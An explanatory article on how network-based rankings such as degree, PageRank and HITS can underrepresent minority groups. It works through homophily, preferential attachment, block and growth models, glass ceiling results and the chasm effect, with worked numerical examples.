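# Ranking people by network position: how it can disadvantage minority groups, and how to measure and correct it

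## How a network is turned into a ranking of people

A network-based ranking orders people by their position in a network of recorded connections, such as friendships, follows, citations or professional contacts. The simplest version ranks people by how many connections they have. More elaborate versions also consider who the connections come from, and the best known of these is Google's PageRank. Websites and institutions use such rankings to suggest accounts to follow, sort scholars and papers, and find job candidates.

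None of these calculations requires data on gender, ethnicity or other group membership. Groups can still have very different shares of the top ranks, because people do not form connections at random. Whether this disadvantages a smaller group, and by how much, depends on the shape of the network and on the score used to rank people.

### Nodes, ties and degree

A network consists of nodes joined by ties (also called edges or links). Here, a node is a person and a tie is a recorded connection between two people. Some ties have a direction, since one person can follow or cite another without being followed or cited back. Facebook friendships have no direction because they are always mutual.

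Suppose five colleagues, Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eli, can follow one another on their company's messaging site. Ana follows only Eli, Eli follows only Carla, and Ben follows only Ana. Carla and Dev each follow both Ana and Ben. Each follow is a tie, so the network has seven ties. A person's degree is the number of ties they have. When ties have a direction, in-degree counts the ties pointing to a person, and out-degree counts those pointing away. Ranked by in-degree, Ana comes first with three followers and Ben second with two, followed by Carla and Eli with one each and Dev with none.

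Direction affects the ranking even in this small example. If the site recorded only that two people were connected, not who followed whom, Ana would have four ties, Ben and Carla three, and Dev and Eli two. Dev, whom nobody follows, would move up to the same rank as Eli.

Centrality is any score of a person's importance based on the pattern of ties. Degree is the simplest centrality, and an obvious objection to it is that it counts every tie equally, no matter who is at the other end.

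### PageRank

Under PageRank, a tie counts for more when it comes from someone who scores high. The method is usually pictured as a walker who, at most steps, follows a random outgoing tie from the current person. Now and then the walker restarts at a random person in the network. A person's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends with them in the long run. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Link Analysis and Web Search*, stress that the walk is a thought experiment, not an accurate model of how anybody browses the web.

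Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau (2024), in *Fairness Rising from the Ranks*, give the rule as a matrix equation. Written out for a single person *i*, it is

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \eta \sum_{j \to i} \frac{x_j}{d_j} + \frac{1-\eta}{N}$$

The sum runs over every person *j* who has a tie pointing at *i*. Each *j*'s current score, $x_j$, is split equally among the people they follow, whose number is the out-degree $d_j$. *N* is the number of people in the network, and $1-\eta$ is the probability of a restart, which gives everyone the same small amount. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, suggested setting $\eta$ to 0.85, which makes the restart probability 0.15. Boldi, Santini and Vigna note in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* that most applications have kept that value, though they call the choice "eminently empirical".

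Before the first update, each of the five colleagues has a score of 1/5, or 0.2. The restart gives each person 0.15/5 = 0.03. Ana receives all of Ben's 0.2, half of Carla's and half of Dev's, which comes to 0.4, so her new score is 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.37. Ben receives the other halves of Carla's and Dev's scores, which come to 0.2, and ends at 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.20. Eli receives all of Ana's 0.2 and Carla receives all of Eli's 0.2, so they also end at 0.20. Dev receives only the restart and ends at 0.03. The five scores still add up to 1.

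On the next update Eli's score rises to about 0.34, because Ana now has 0.37 to pass on and Eli is the only person she follows. After many more rounds the scores stop changing, with Ana at 0.284, Eli at 0.272, Carla at 0.261, Ben at 0.154 and Dev at 0.030. Eli ranks second with only one follower because that follower is Ana, who has the highest score. Ben has dropped to fourth place despite having two followers.

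The restart is there to stop scores from collecting in dead ends. Suppose Eli followed Ana back instead of following Carla. Without restarts, a walker who reached either of them could never leave the pair, and everyone else's score would fall to zero.

Without restarts, on a connected, undirected network, a person's PageRank is proportional to their degree, the number of ties they have. If each person's score equals their degree, they pass one unit along every tie and receive one unit back, so the update leaves every score unchanged. Only these scores and their multiples have this property. In the undirected version of the example, Ana would have 4/14 of the total, Ben and Carla 3/14 each, and Dev and Eli 2/14 each. Restarts make the match approximate, but it remains close enough that *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2018) cites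 degree as an approximation to PageRank in undirected networks.

### HITS

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg designed a different method, HITS (Hyperlink-Induced Topic Search), for finding the best web pages on a broad topic. It rests on the observation that prominent sources often do not link to each other. Competing newspapers, for instance, rarely do, but somebody's list of newspapers links to many of them at once. Kleinberg, in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, therefore gave every node two scores, one as an "authority" and one as a "hub". A good authority is a node that many good hubs point to, and a good hub is a node that points to many good authorities. The definition is circular, and two updates, applied in turn, resolve it:

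$$a(p) = \sum_{q \to p} h(q), \qquad h(p) = \sum_{p \to q} a(q)$$

A node's authority score *a* is the sum of the hub scores of the nodes that point to it, and its hub score *h* is the sum of the authority scores of the nodes it points to. The algorithm updates these scores repeatedly and rescales them after each round, because they would otherwise grow without limit.

If all hub scores start at 1, the colleagues' first authority scores are their in-degrees. Carla and Dev, who both follow Ana and Ben, then get hub scores of 3 + 2 = 5. Ben gets 3, and Ana and Eli get 1 each. In the next round, Ana's authority score rises to 13 and Ben's to 10. Carla's and Eli's stay at 1 in this and every later round, because each has a single follower who follows nobody else. Ana's and Ben's scores keep multiplying, so after rescaling, Ana and Ben end up with the entire total between them.

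| Person | In-degree | PageRank after one update | Final PageRank | Final HITS authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0.370 | 0.284 | 0.56 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.44 |
| Carla | 1 | 0.200 | 0.261 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Eli | 1 | 0.200 | 0.272 | 0 |

### Groups in the network

Suppose Carla and Eli make up the company's legal team and the other three work in sales. The lawyers are then the minority, which Karimi and most other researchers on this subject define as the group with fewer members in the network being studied. For example, women are a minority in many engineering departments, and men are a minority in many nursing schools. A minority in this sense is not always disadvantaged. Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier (2022) point out in *Minorities in networks and algorithms* that some small groups hold a disproportionate number of the powerful positions.

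The top-*k* share is the fraction of the first *k* places that the minority holds. Lawyers are the minority among the five colleagues, making up two of the five, or 40%. Their share of the top two places is zero by in-degree, one half by PageRank and zero by HITS. Under proportional representation, a group's share of the top places equals its share of the population. Here that would be 40%, which is impossible with only two places. This invented example shows nothing about minorities in general, but it shows that the same ties can produce quite different shares under different scores.

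Homophily is the tendency to form ties within one's own group. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of research on homophily, reports it in marriage, friendship, advice at work and appearing together in public. The review cites a study of American schools in which third-graders had two thirds as many cross-race friendships as chance would have produced, and middle-school pupils had a tenth as many. Heterophily is the opposite tendency, as in dating among heterosexual people, where nearly every tie joins a man and a woman.

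To measure either one, the share of ties within groups has to be compared with the share expected by chance. Four of the seven follows among the colleagues, or 57%, stay within a team. Of the 20 possible follows, 8 would have stayed within a team, so chance would give 40%, and the network is somewhat homophilous. In a population split 90 to 10, though, indifferent people would keep about 82% of their ties within their own group because most of the people they could meet belong to the larger one. For this reason, Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, warn against using the raw fraction of within-group ties to compare networks with different group sizes. McPherson and colleagues separate the "baseline" homophily that group sizes produce from any excess over it. This problem does not arise in simulated networks, because the researcher sets the tendency directly.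 Karimi, Génois and colleagues use a number *h* that runs from 0, where people form ties only with the other group, through 0.5, where they are indifferent, to 1, where they form ties only with their own.

The remaining concept is preferential attachment, a rule for network growth in which newcomers link to people in proportion to the ties those people already have. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert built a growth model on this rule in *Emergence of scaling in random networks*. Their examples include new actors who get supporting roles beside established stars and new papers that cite papers that are already widely cited. In the directionless version of the colleagues' network, a sixth person who forms one tie would choose Ana with probability 4/14 and Dev with probability 2/14. If that person chooses Ana, her lead grows, and the seventh person becomes more likely to choose her too.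 Combined with homophily, this process can keep a smaller group low in rankings by degree.

### Why the top places matter most, and where such rankings are in use

Readers do not give every place in a ranking the same attention. A one-word web search turns up millions of relevant pages, but Easley and Kleinberg observe that the searcher will want to look at only a few. They describe how a change in Google's formula could ruin small companies by pushing them off the first screen of results. Exposure is the attention that a place in a list is likely to receive, and it falls with rank. This difference is self-reinforcing because top results draw a disproportionate number of clicks and new links, which then count in the next ranking. A group could therefore hold its full share of the first thousand places but miss most of the attention if it had none of the first ten.

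People now rely on ranked lists to decide "whom to follow, whom to cite, or whom to hire" (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2021, *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*). Twitter's Who-to-Follow feature suggested accounts based on who already followed whom. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, uses citations, which are directed ties between papers and, indirectly, between their authors. Recruiters search databases of candidates, some of them on professional networking sites where profiles are connected to one another. Systems differ in how much network position affects the order, and search companies keep their formulas secret.

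### What a tie stands for

Ranking by ties makes sense only if a tie means something, and it is usually taken to be an endorsement. Kleinberg argued that whoever creates a link to a page "has in some measure conferred authority" on it, and that counting such judgments reveals things that the page's own text cannot. He also noted that many links exist for navigation and others are paid advertisements. Easley and Kleinberg add that a link can express criticism, but they hope that such exceptions average out over many links.

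Network scores sometimes agree with expert judgment. Easley and Kleinberg describe a study in which James Fowler and Sangick Jeon applied hub and authority scores to two centuries of citations among US Supreme Court decisions. The decisions with high authority scores matched legal experts' views of which cases were most important. *Roe v. Wade* gained authority very quickly, while *Brown v. Board of Education* took about a decade to start gaining it. Fowler and Jeon argue that this delay also fits the experts' views, since legal scholars often describe *Brown* as a weak precedent until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 strengthened it.

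A page can be important in a network without being relevant to a question. When Kleinberg ranked pages for the query "java" by in-degree alone, the top results were two good sites on the programming language, advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon Books. The unrelated pages had many incoming links whatever the topic. Search engines therefore consider both network position and relevance. According to the section on *PageRank* in Stanford's online textbook on information retrieval, an engine combines a page's PageRank with hundreds of other features, such as how closely its text matches the query.

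Network position is an even weaker guide to merit when the nodes are people, because people can form ties only with those they meet. McPherson and colleagues trace ties to neighbourhoods, families, workplaces and voluntary organisations, all of which bring some people together and keep others apart. In *Social capital II*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) measured this for social class, using the friendships of 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. People of below-average socioeconomic status had a smaller share of high-status friends than better-off people did. About half of the difference came from exposure, which they define as how many high-status people belonged to the same schools, workplaces, congregations and other groups. The other half came from lower rates of friendship across class lines within those groups.

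Even that second half evidently depends on the setting as well as on taste. In their neighbourhoods, lower-status people befriended higher-status people 17% less often than the presence of higher-status people there would predict. In religious congregations there was no such shortfall, though members of those congregations showed a much larger one everywhere else in their lives. Arrangements within a setting can matter too, such as sorting a school's pupils into separate classes. Chetty and colleagues also found that higher-status people have more friends on average. Ranking these users by number of friends would therefore tend to put better-off people nearer the top, and the ranking would at least partly reflect where people had gone to school and who else was there.

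## Why smaller groups can fall in rankings by number of ties

A group can hold few of the top places in a ranking by degree even if its members are as sociable, well-off and well regarded as everyone else. This can happen just because the group is smaller and people in the network somewhat prefer their own group. The main reason is that members of a small group have few people of their own kind to connect with, and the many people outside the group are less inclined to connect with them. Members of the large group lose little by having fewer ties to the small group, because they have plenty of their own kind to connect with.

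The effect of homophily on the smaller group's ranking depends on how ties form. In some models, everyone is present from the start and ties form by chance. In others, the network grows by preferential attachment. The smaller group ranks lower in both kinds of model when homophily is moderate, but the results differ when homophily is complete.

### A fixed population

The stochastic block model is a standard way to generate a random network with groups in it. In the version that Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk (2025), in *Minority Representation in Network Rankings*, analyse, everyone belongs to either a minority or a majority. Any two people have a tie with a probability that depends only on their groups: $p_1$ for two minority members, $p_2$ for two majority members and $q$ for a mixed pair. If the groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, the expected number of ties per person is

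$$\text{minority: } (n_1-1)\,p_1 + n_2\,q \qquad\qquad \text{majority: } (n_2-1)\,p_2 + n_1\,q$$

In a network of 1,000 people, 20% of them in the minority, suppose that any two people have a tie with probability 0.05 if they are in the same group and 0.01 if they are not. A minority member can then expect about 18 ties (199 × 0.05 + 800 × 0.01), and a majority member about 42 (799 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.01). Both groups prefer their own members equally strongly, but a majority member has 799 potential partners in their own group, while a minority member has 199.

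People's numbers of ties vary by chance around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 4 in the minority and 6 in the majority. It takes about 49 ties to be among the 100 people in the top 10%. A minority member with 49 ties would be more than seven standard deviations above the group's average, so the minority's share of the top 10% is practically zero.

The minority could draw level by being more close-knit. To reach an average of 42, its members would need 34 ties within the group, which takes a within-group probability of 34/199, or about 0.17. That is more than three times the majority's. In a large network, the majority's lead in expected ties is approximately

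$$n\,\big[(1-\kappa)(p_2-q) - \kappa\,(p_1-q)\big]$$

where $\kappa$ is the minority's share of the population. Each group's preference for itself counts in proportion to the group's size, so a 20% minority needs four times as strong a preference as the majority to break even.

Weaker homophily can also produce a shortfall. If the probability of a tie is 0.05 within groups and 0.045 across them, the minority averages about 46 ties and the majority about 49, a difference that people in the network probably wouldn't notice. Shen and colleagues derive a formula for the minority's share at any depth of the ranking. It treats the numbers of ties in each group as a bell curve and finds the cut-off that leaves the right number of people above it. Here it gives the minority a little under 10% of the places in the top 10%, and about 6% of those in the top 1%. The two curves overlap almost completely,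 but a small shift between them makes a large relative difference far out in their tails.

Shen and colleagues also prove that the outcome changes abruptly as networks get larger. The gap in expected ties grows in proportion to the number of people, while the random scatter grows only with its square root. If the preference for one's own group weakens quickly enough as the network grows, the scatter becomes much larger than the gap, and the minority gets its proportional share however far down the ranking one looks. If the majority's lead stays clearly larger than the scatter, the minority's share of the top places falls to zero, and in the limit every majority member ranks above every minority member. A sufficiently close-knit minority can instead take all the top places. Partial representation occurs only in a narrow band between these outcomes.

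Real rankings are unlikely to be so clear-cut, because the basic block model gives everyone in a group the same expected number of ties. Shen and colleagues extend their results to networks in which people within a group also differ from one another, and find that under-representation can still arise. They also report that a sparser network gives a more unbalanced ranking when the minority's size and the strength of homophily are held fixed. When ties are rare, the number of ties per person varies less by chance, so a gap of a given size between the groups shows more clearly in the ranking.

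### When ties within the group replace other ties

In the block model, a minority can raise its within-group tie probability without losing any outside ties, which people with limited time may not be able to do. Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024), in *Stronger together?*, assume instead that when a group becomes more inclined to form ties within itself, it becomes less inclined to form them with outsiders by the same amount. The chance of a tie between a minority and a majority member is the average of the two groups' inclinations towards each other, so a change in one group's inclination changes that chance by half as much.

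Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 people are in the minority, and the minority's inclination towards itself rises by 0.1. Each minority member gains about 20 ties within the group but loses 40 outside it, a net loss of about 20, while each majority member loses 10. A minority that already had fewer ties per person therefore falls about 10 further behind.

With a minority of 300, each minority member gains 30 ties and loses 35, while each majority member loses 15, so the gap now narrows by about 10 ties. The gap narrows only when the minority is larger than 25% of the population, whatever the majority's own homophily. Oliveira and colleagues call the situation below that size a "homophily trap". Their formulas also imply that when the minority is between a quarter and a third of the population, its members still lose ties, but fewer than majority members do. Minority members end up with more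 ties than before only if their group is larger than a third.

Oliveira and colleagues note that experiments on social conventions also found a tipping point at around 25%. This may be a coincidence, because the figure in their model depends on the rate at which one kind of tie replaces the other. It is safer to conclude that becoming more close-knit helps a minority less, or harms it, when the group loses outside ties as a result, and that the smallest groups have the most to lose.

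### A network that grows

Few networks appear all at once. In the growth model of Karimi and colleagues, people join one at a time, and each newcomer forms a fixed number of ties, *m*, with people who are already there. The model combines preferential attachment with homophily. A newcomer *j* chooses an existing person *i* with probability

$$\Pi_i = \frac{h_{ij}\,k_i}{\sum_l h_{lj}\,k_l}$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of ties that *i* already has. The factor $h_{ij}$ is *h* if the newcomer and *i* belong to the same group and 1 − *h* otherwise. With *h* = 0.8, someone from the newcomer's own group who has 10 ties gets a weight of 8, and someone from the other group needs 40 ties to get the same weight.

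The minority's share of all ties settles down as the network grows. Each newcomer adds *m* ties, and each tie has two ends, so 2*m* tie ends come into the network per newcomer. Let *Cm* be the number of these that belong to the minority on average, which makes its share of all ties *C*/2. If *f* is the minority's share of the population, *C* has to satisfy

$$C = f + f\,\frac{hC}{hC+(1-h)(2-C)} + (1-f)\,\frac{(1-h)C}{(1-h)C+h(2-C)}$$

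The *f* by itself stands for the ties that minority newcomers bring. The first fraction is the chance that a minority newcomer's tie goes to a minority member, and the second is the chance that a majority newcomer's tie does.

For a minority of 20% and *h* = 0.8, the solution is *C* ≈ 0.324, so the minority has 16.2% of all ties. Only 44% of minority newcomers' ties go to their own group, despite their strong preference for it, because the majority has many more people and ties. Fewer than 5% of majority newcomers' ties go to the minority.

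A share of 16.2% for 20% of the people is a modest shortfall. It becomes a large one near the top because of the way individual degrees grow. Karimi and colleagues show that a person's degree increases as a power of time, $t^{\beta}$, with a different exponent β for each group. Their formulas for the exponents simplify to

$$\beta_{\text{min}} = 1-\frac{f}{C}, \qquad \beta_{\text{maj}} = 1-\frac{1-f}{2-C}$$

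Each exponent is the fraction of a group's ties that later arrivals initiated. The group's members formed the rest when they joined. A group with a proportional share of ties has an exponent of 0.5. In the example, the minority's exponent is about 0.383 and the majority's about 0.523.

This difference compounds over time. If a minority member and a majority member join at the same moment with 10 ties each, and the network then grows to 100 times its size, the minority member will have about 58 ties and the majority member about 111. This assumes that each has the same appeal to their own group.

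Since the earliest members have had the longest to accumulate ties, the exponents also determine how many people in each group reach a given degree. The fraction with at least *K* ties is

$$\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A ranking of the whole network applies the same cut-off *K* to everyone. If *K* is set so that 10% of all people are above it, the minority gets about 10% of those places. Its share falls to about 4.7% in the top 1% and 2% in the top 0.1%. Someone who looked only at average degrees would miss most of this.

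These percentages are approximations for large networks. The equations behind them describe smooth growth and leave out chance, which matters a great deal when the top 0.1% of a network is five people. But Karimi and colleagues found that the exponents from simulations of 5,000 people agreed closely with their formulas, and the four real networks they examined broadly follow the predicted pattern. They also use the equations to calculate how much lower the minority's degree cut-off must be to cancel the shortfall.

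### Why the gap reverses, and why it closes

The same equations produce very different results for other values of *h*. The table applies them to a minority of 20%.

| Homophily *h* | Minority's share of all ties | β, minority | β, majority | Minority's share of top 10% | Minority's share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only across groups) | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.76 | 0.32 | 57% | 94% |
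| 0.5 (indifferent) | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 0.42 | 0.52 | 13% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.38 | 0.52 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 14% | 9% |
| 1 (only within groups) | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% |

At *h* = 0, every tie joins a minority member to a majority member, so each group has half of the tie ends. The minority has a quarter as many people as the majority, so its members have four times as many ties on average. Preferential attachment then widens this gap, and minority members take nearly all the top places. In a heterophilous network, therefore, the majority is underrepresented at the top.

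Heterophily can raise a 20% minority's share of all ties by 30 percentage points, but homophily never lowers it by more than about 4. Homophily still hurts members of the minority far more than it helps members of the majority, because the ties the minority loses are spread across a much larger group. The majority's exponent therefore barely changes in the homophilous half of the table.

Karimi and colleagues place the minority's low point near *h* = 0.8. Solving the equations for a 20% minority gives a value closer to 0.75, but the curve is fairly flat there. Beyond the low point, more homophily helps the minority, because the effect depends on both how many ties the minority keeps from its own newcomers and how many it loses from the majority's.

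As *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the fraction of minority newcomers' ties that stay in the group goes from 20% to 44%. Minority newcomers are only a fifth of all arrivals, so this gains the minority only about 5% of all new ties. Meanwhile, the fraction of majority newcomers' ties that go to the minority drops from 20% to under 5%, so the minority loses about 12% of all new ties. As *h* rises from 0.8 to 1, the minority gains more than it loses. It gains about 11% of all new ties as its own newcomers stop connecting with the majority altogether, and it loses only about 4% because few of the majority newcomers' ties still went to the minority at 0.8.

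At *h* = 1, or complete homophily, the population has split into two separate networks that grow by the same rule, so each group has its proportional share of ties and of top places. But when Karimi and colleagues simulated the spread of information from one random person to another, it took drastically longer to pass between the groups once *h* reached 0.9, and it never passed between them at *h* = 1.

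The block model shows no such recovery when the two groups have the same within-group probability. In the example of 1,000 people, setting the cross-group probability to zero leaves minority members with about 10 ties each and majority members with about 40, so the gap widens from 24 ties to 30. Each additional member of a person's own group is another chance of a tie in the block model, so people in larger groups have more ties. In the growth model, by contrast, each newcomer forms *m* ties however many people there are to choose from. Degree also depends on group size in Oliveira and colleagues' model, so it also shows no recovery when neither group forms ties with the other.

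Which assumption is better depends on what limits the number of ties. Reference lists are usually of similar length within a field, whatever the size of the author's group, which is close to the growth model. Chance meetings at a conference are closer to the block model, because people in a larger group meet more members of their own group. A segregated minority could therefore rank proportionally by citations but be nearly absent from the top by conference meetings.

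Both groups had the same *h* in all these cases, but one group can be more homophilous than the other. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) studies such differences in a similar growth model. If the majority is at least as homophilous as the minority, its members' networks outgrow those of the minority in the long run, except where homophily is absent or complete. A more homophilous minority can outgrow the majority if the difference in homophily is large or the groups are nearly equal in size. In Karimi and colleagues' equations, a 20% minority with *h* = 0.95 facing a majority with *h* = 0.6 gets about 26% of all ties, because it keeps nearly all of its own newcomers' ties and still attracts many from the majority's. Knowing that a network is homophilous overall is therefore not enough to predict which group will have more ties per member.

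### The glass ceiling theorem

*Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks* (Avin, Mathieu and colleagues, 2015) proved what happens to the very top of such a ranking as the network keeps growing. Its growth model combines a minority group, homophily and preferential attachment. Each newcomer forms one tie, picking an existing person with probability proportional to degree. If both belong to the same group, the tie forms. If they don't, it forms with probability ρ, and otherwise the newcomer picks again. This is Karimi and colleagues' rule in a different form, with ρ = (1 − *h*)/*h*, so *h* = 0.8 corresponds to ρ = 0.25.

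One example is doctoral students choosing mentors in a field where most students are men. Some students turn away from a mentor of the other gender, and men and women do so at the same rate. Because most students are men, a female professor loses a large share of her potential students this way, while a male professor loses only a small share. Every student still finds a mentor, so the disadvantage falls entirely on professors. It grows when later students prefer mentors who already have many students.

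Avin and colleagues distinguish several kinds of disadvantage. "Power inequality" means that the minority's average degree stays below the majority's by some fixed proportion. A "tail glass ceiling" means that, for some rising degree threshold, minority members become a negligible share of the people above it. A "moment glass ceiling" compares the two groups' average squared degree, which gives much more weight to people with very many ties. This ceiling is "strong" if the minority's average squared degree, divided by the majority's, tends to zero.

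They prove that the process produces a strong glass ceiling when all three ingredients are present, and that removing any one of them prevents it. Complete segregation also prevents it, because each group then grows on its own.

This follows from the growth exponents. If a person's degree grows as $t^{\beta}$, its square grows as $t^{2\beta}$. The average of this square over everyone who has joined stays bounded if β is below 0.5 and grows without limit if β is above 0.5. By the formulas given earlier, β is below 0.5 exactly when a group has less than its proportional share of ties. Incomplete homophily, however mild, therefore gives one group a β below 0.5 and the other a β above 0.5.

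Even a very large network can be far from this limit. For a 20% minority and *h* = 0.8, the smooth approximation gives a ratio of average squares of about 0.4 in a network of a thousand people, 0.2 in a network of a million and 0.12 in a network of a billion. The theorem describes only the limit, so it does not imply that the minority has vanished from the top of any existing network.

A minority can be under-represented even without preferential attachment. If newcomers in the growth model ignored degree and chose at random, subject only to the same homophily of 0.8, a 20% minority would have about 17.4% of all ties, only slightly more than the 16.2% it has with preferential attachment. It would also still hold less than its share of the top places. When both groups behave alike, however, under-representation does require the other two ingredients, homophily and unequal group sizes. Group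 size makes no difference to a person's prospects if people have no preference between groups, and neither group has an advantage if the two are the same size.

The theorem's claim that all three are necessary also depends on how one measures a glass ceiling. The block model with tie probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 has no preferential attachment, yet the minority is practically absent from the top 10%. But the ratio of average squared degrees settles at about 0.18 as the network grows, rather than approaching zero, because nobody in either group is very far from the group's average. Preferential attachment drives the ratio to zero by creating stars with hundreds of times as many ties as ordinary members. The minority's share of the top places can collapse with or without stars, and it is the more relevant measure for someone concerned with who appears on the first page of a ranking.

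### When ties have a direction

In the growth model, the minority does even worse when people are ranked by in-degree. If each newcomer's ties are follows of people already in the network, a 20% minority with *h* = 0.8 receives only 12.4% of the follows. Its share of all tie ends is higher, at 16.2%, because that figure also includes the follows its own members send, which don't count toward their in-degree.

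In *A Directed, Bi-Populated Preferential Attachment Model*, Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues (2021) study a more flexible process. At each step, a newcomer follows an existing person, an existing person follows a newcomer, or one existing person follows another. People with many followers are likely to gain more, and people who follow many others are likely to follow more. Each group can have its own level of homophily. Nettasinghe and colleagues show that the numbers of followers and of people followed both have power-law distributions, in which a few people have far more than the rest, and derive the exponents for each group.

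The solved special cases show the same pattern as undirected networks. When both groups are indifferent, or both are completely homophilous and existing members do not follow one another, the two groups have the same exponents regardless of size. When both are completely heterophilous, the smaller group has more people with very many followers. In a case with no counterpart in the symmetrical growth model, one group follows only its own members and the other follows only outsiders, so everyone follows only the first group. The smaller this favoured group is, the more its members tend to have many followers and follow few people in return, so the majority can be the group that hits a glass ceiling.

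Nettasinghe and colleagues use their own definition of a glass ceiling. For each group, they divide the number of people with at least *k* followers by the number who follow at least *k* others. A group faces a glass ceiling if its ratio becomes negligible relative to the other group's as *k* increases. The division is meant to discount popularity that people gain by following others who then follow them back. An undirected network can't have a glass ceiling by this definition, because everyone's two counts are equal. A group could also hold few of the top places by follower count without facing a glass ceiling in this sense, if few of its members followed many people either.

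*Emergence of Structural Inequalities in Scientific Citation Networks* (2021), a companion paper by the same research team, applies the model to average citations. It attributes disparities to homophily, preferential attachment, group size and the rate at which a field integrates newcomers. Small size magnifies whatever advantage or disadvantage the pattern of preferences creates for a group. For example, when the smaller group is an elite, such as researchers at top-ranked institutions, the disparity in its favour is larger when the group is smaller.

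### Missing from the bottom as well as the top

In the growth model with homophily, the minority's share falls steadily from the bottom of the ranking to the top. In *Chasm in Hegemony*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021) found that in some real networks the minority's share instead rises with degree, peaks in the middle and then declines. They call this the "chasm effect" because people looking at different ends of the ranking could agree that there is a bias but disagree about its direction.

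Their main evidence comes from chat groups, ranked by number of members. On QQ, a Chinese messaging service, women made up 42.5% of the approximately 273 million users whose gender was known, and the authors counted a chat group as female-dominated if its share of women was higher than that. The proportion of female-dominated groups rose with size up to about 55 members, then fell. In a collection of political WhatsApp groups in India, 28% of groups opposed the ruling party, making them the minority. Their proportion rose with size up to about 85 members, then fell. But the WhatsApp data leave out groups with fewer than 52 members, so the bottom of that ranking consists of medium-sized groups.

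Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which people sometimes choose chat groups with probability proportional to size and sometimes pick any group with equal chance. The model produces a chasm only if homophily applies to the size-driven choices and not to the random ones. Random choices give small groups a chance to grow. Homophily in the size-driven choices steers majority members towards the largest groups, most of which belong to the majority, and minority members away from them. As a result, minority groups tend to stop growing at a medium size.

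In other versions of the model, if homophily applies equally to both ways of choosing, or if nobody chooses at random, the glass ceiling remains but the chasm disappears. If homophily applies only to the random choices, the glass ceiling disappears too, because large groups of both kinds then attract members equally well. The outcome therefore depends on which choices homophily affects as well as how strong it is. For example, a social network might produce different results depending on whether people favor their own group when choosing celebrities to follow or strangers to talk to.

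Because of the chasm, the choice of cut-off can determine which gender is over-represented, even when the population and ties stay the same. In a simulation with the QQ data, an advertiser who posted only in groups above a certain size reached disproportionately many men if the threshold was over 63 members, and disproportionately many women if it was 63 or lower.

It is less clear how common the effect is among people ranked by their own ties. Zhang and colleagues report a similar rise and fall in a network of QQ users who share a chat group, and in one of about 554,000 Instagram users. Women were 54.4% of the Instagram users, so group size cannot explain a shortfall of women at the top of that network. The researchers treated women as the disadvantaged group partly because the distribution of ties was skewed against them. The fit to the WhatsApp data is also weak, since the model reproduced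 the chasm there only after the researchers adjusted parameters they had estimated from the data. They caution that the chasm is not inevitable, and that in some networks a minority loses ground at every level.

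## What PageRank and HITS do to the gap

PageRank and HITS take into account more than a person's direct ties, so they could shrink, copy or widen the gap in ties between a minority and a majority. In a connected, undirected network, PageRank without restarts is proportional to degree, so it copies the gap exactly. When ties have a direction, the effect on the gap depends on which score is used, how the groups link to each other and how far up the ranking one looks.

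### PageRank in a directed network

Take the growth model of Karimi and colleagues again, with a 20% minority and *h* = 0.8, and let each newcomer follow people who are already there. About 43.6% of minority members' follows go to their own group, while only 4.6% of majority members' follows go to the minority. If high and low scorers within a group divide their follows between the groups in the same way, the minority's share of all PageRank, *s*, satisfies

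$$s = 0.85\,\big[\,0.436\,s + 0.046\,(1-s)\,\big] + 0.15 \times 0.2$$

The bracket adds up the PageRank that members of each group pass to the minority, and the last term is the minority's share of the restarts. The minority's total share of PageRank comes to about 10.4%, which is lower than the 12.4% of follows it receives, so PageRank makes its total share worse here.

A walker who starts at a random person and takes one step reaches a minority member 12.4% of the time. The walker is now more likely to be in the majority than at the start, so the second step reaches the minority only 9.4% of the time. After many steps the figure settles near 7.6%. PageRank averages over walks of all lengths, and its restarts keep moving the minority's share back towards 20%.

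The majority sends 80% of the follows in this example, so one would expect its preferences to matter most. Espín-Noboa and colleagues found that they did in simulated networks of 2,000 people and about 6,000 follows. Their program repeatedly picks someone to create a follow, favouring people with a high "activity" score. It then picks a target with probability proportional to in-degree times homophily. The minority made up between 10% and 50% of the population, and each group had its own homophily, from 0 to 1. For each network, they compared the minority's share of the top places, at many cut-offs, with its share of the population, and averaged the differences. They counted a ranking as fair if the average was within five percentage points of zero.

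PageRank gave a 10% minority too few top places when the majority's homophily (its preference for linking within the group) was at least 0.7 and at least as high as the minority's. When both groups preferred to link to their own members, a small minority reached its share only if its preference was stronger than the majority's. Minorities usually held more than their share when the majority preferred to link to the minority. When neither group had a preference, the ranking was fair regardless of the minority's size.

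Espín-Noboa and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the average difference from the network's settings. The majority's homophily accounted for 61% of the predictive importance, the minority's homophily for 31% and the minority's size for 8%. These figures depend on the settings they simulated. Homophily varied over its whole possible range, and group size would probably look more important in a collection of networks where homophily varied less.

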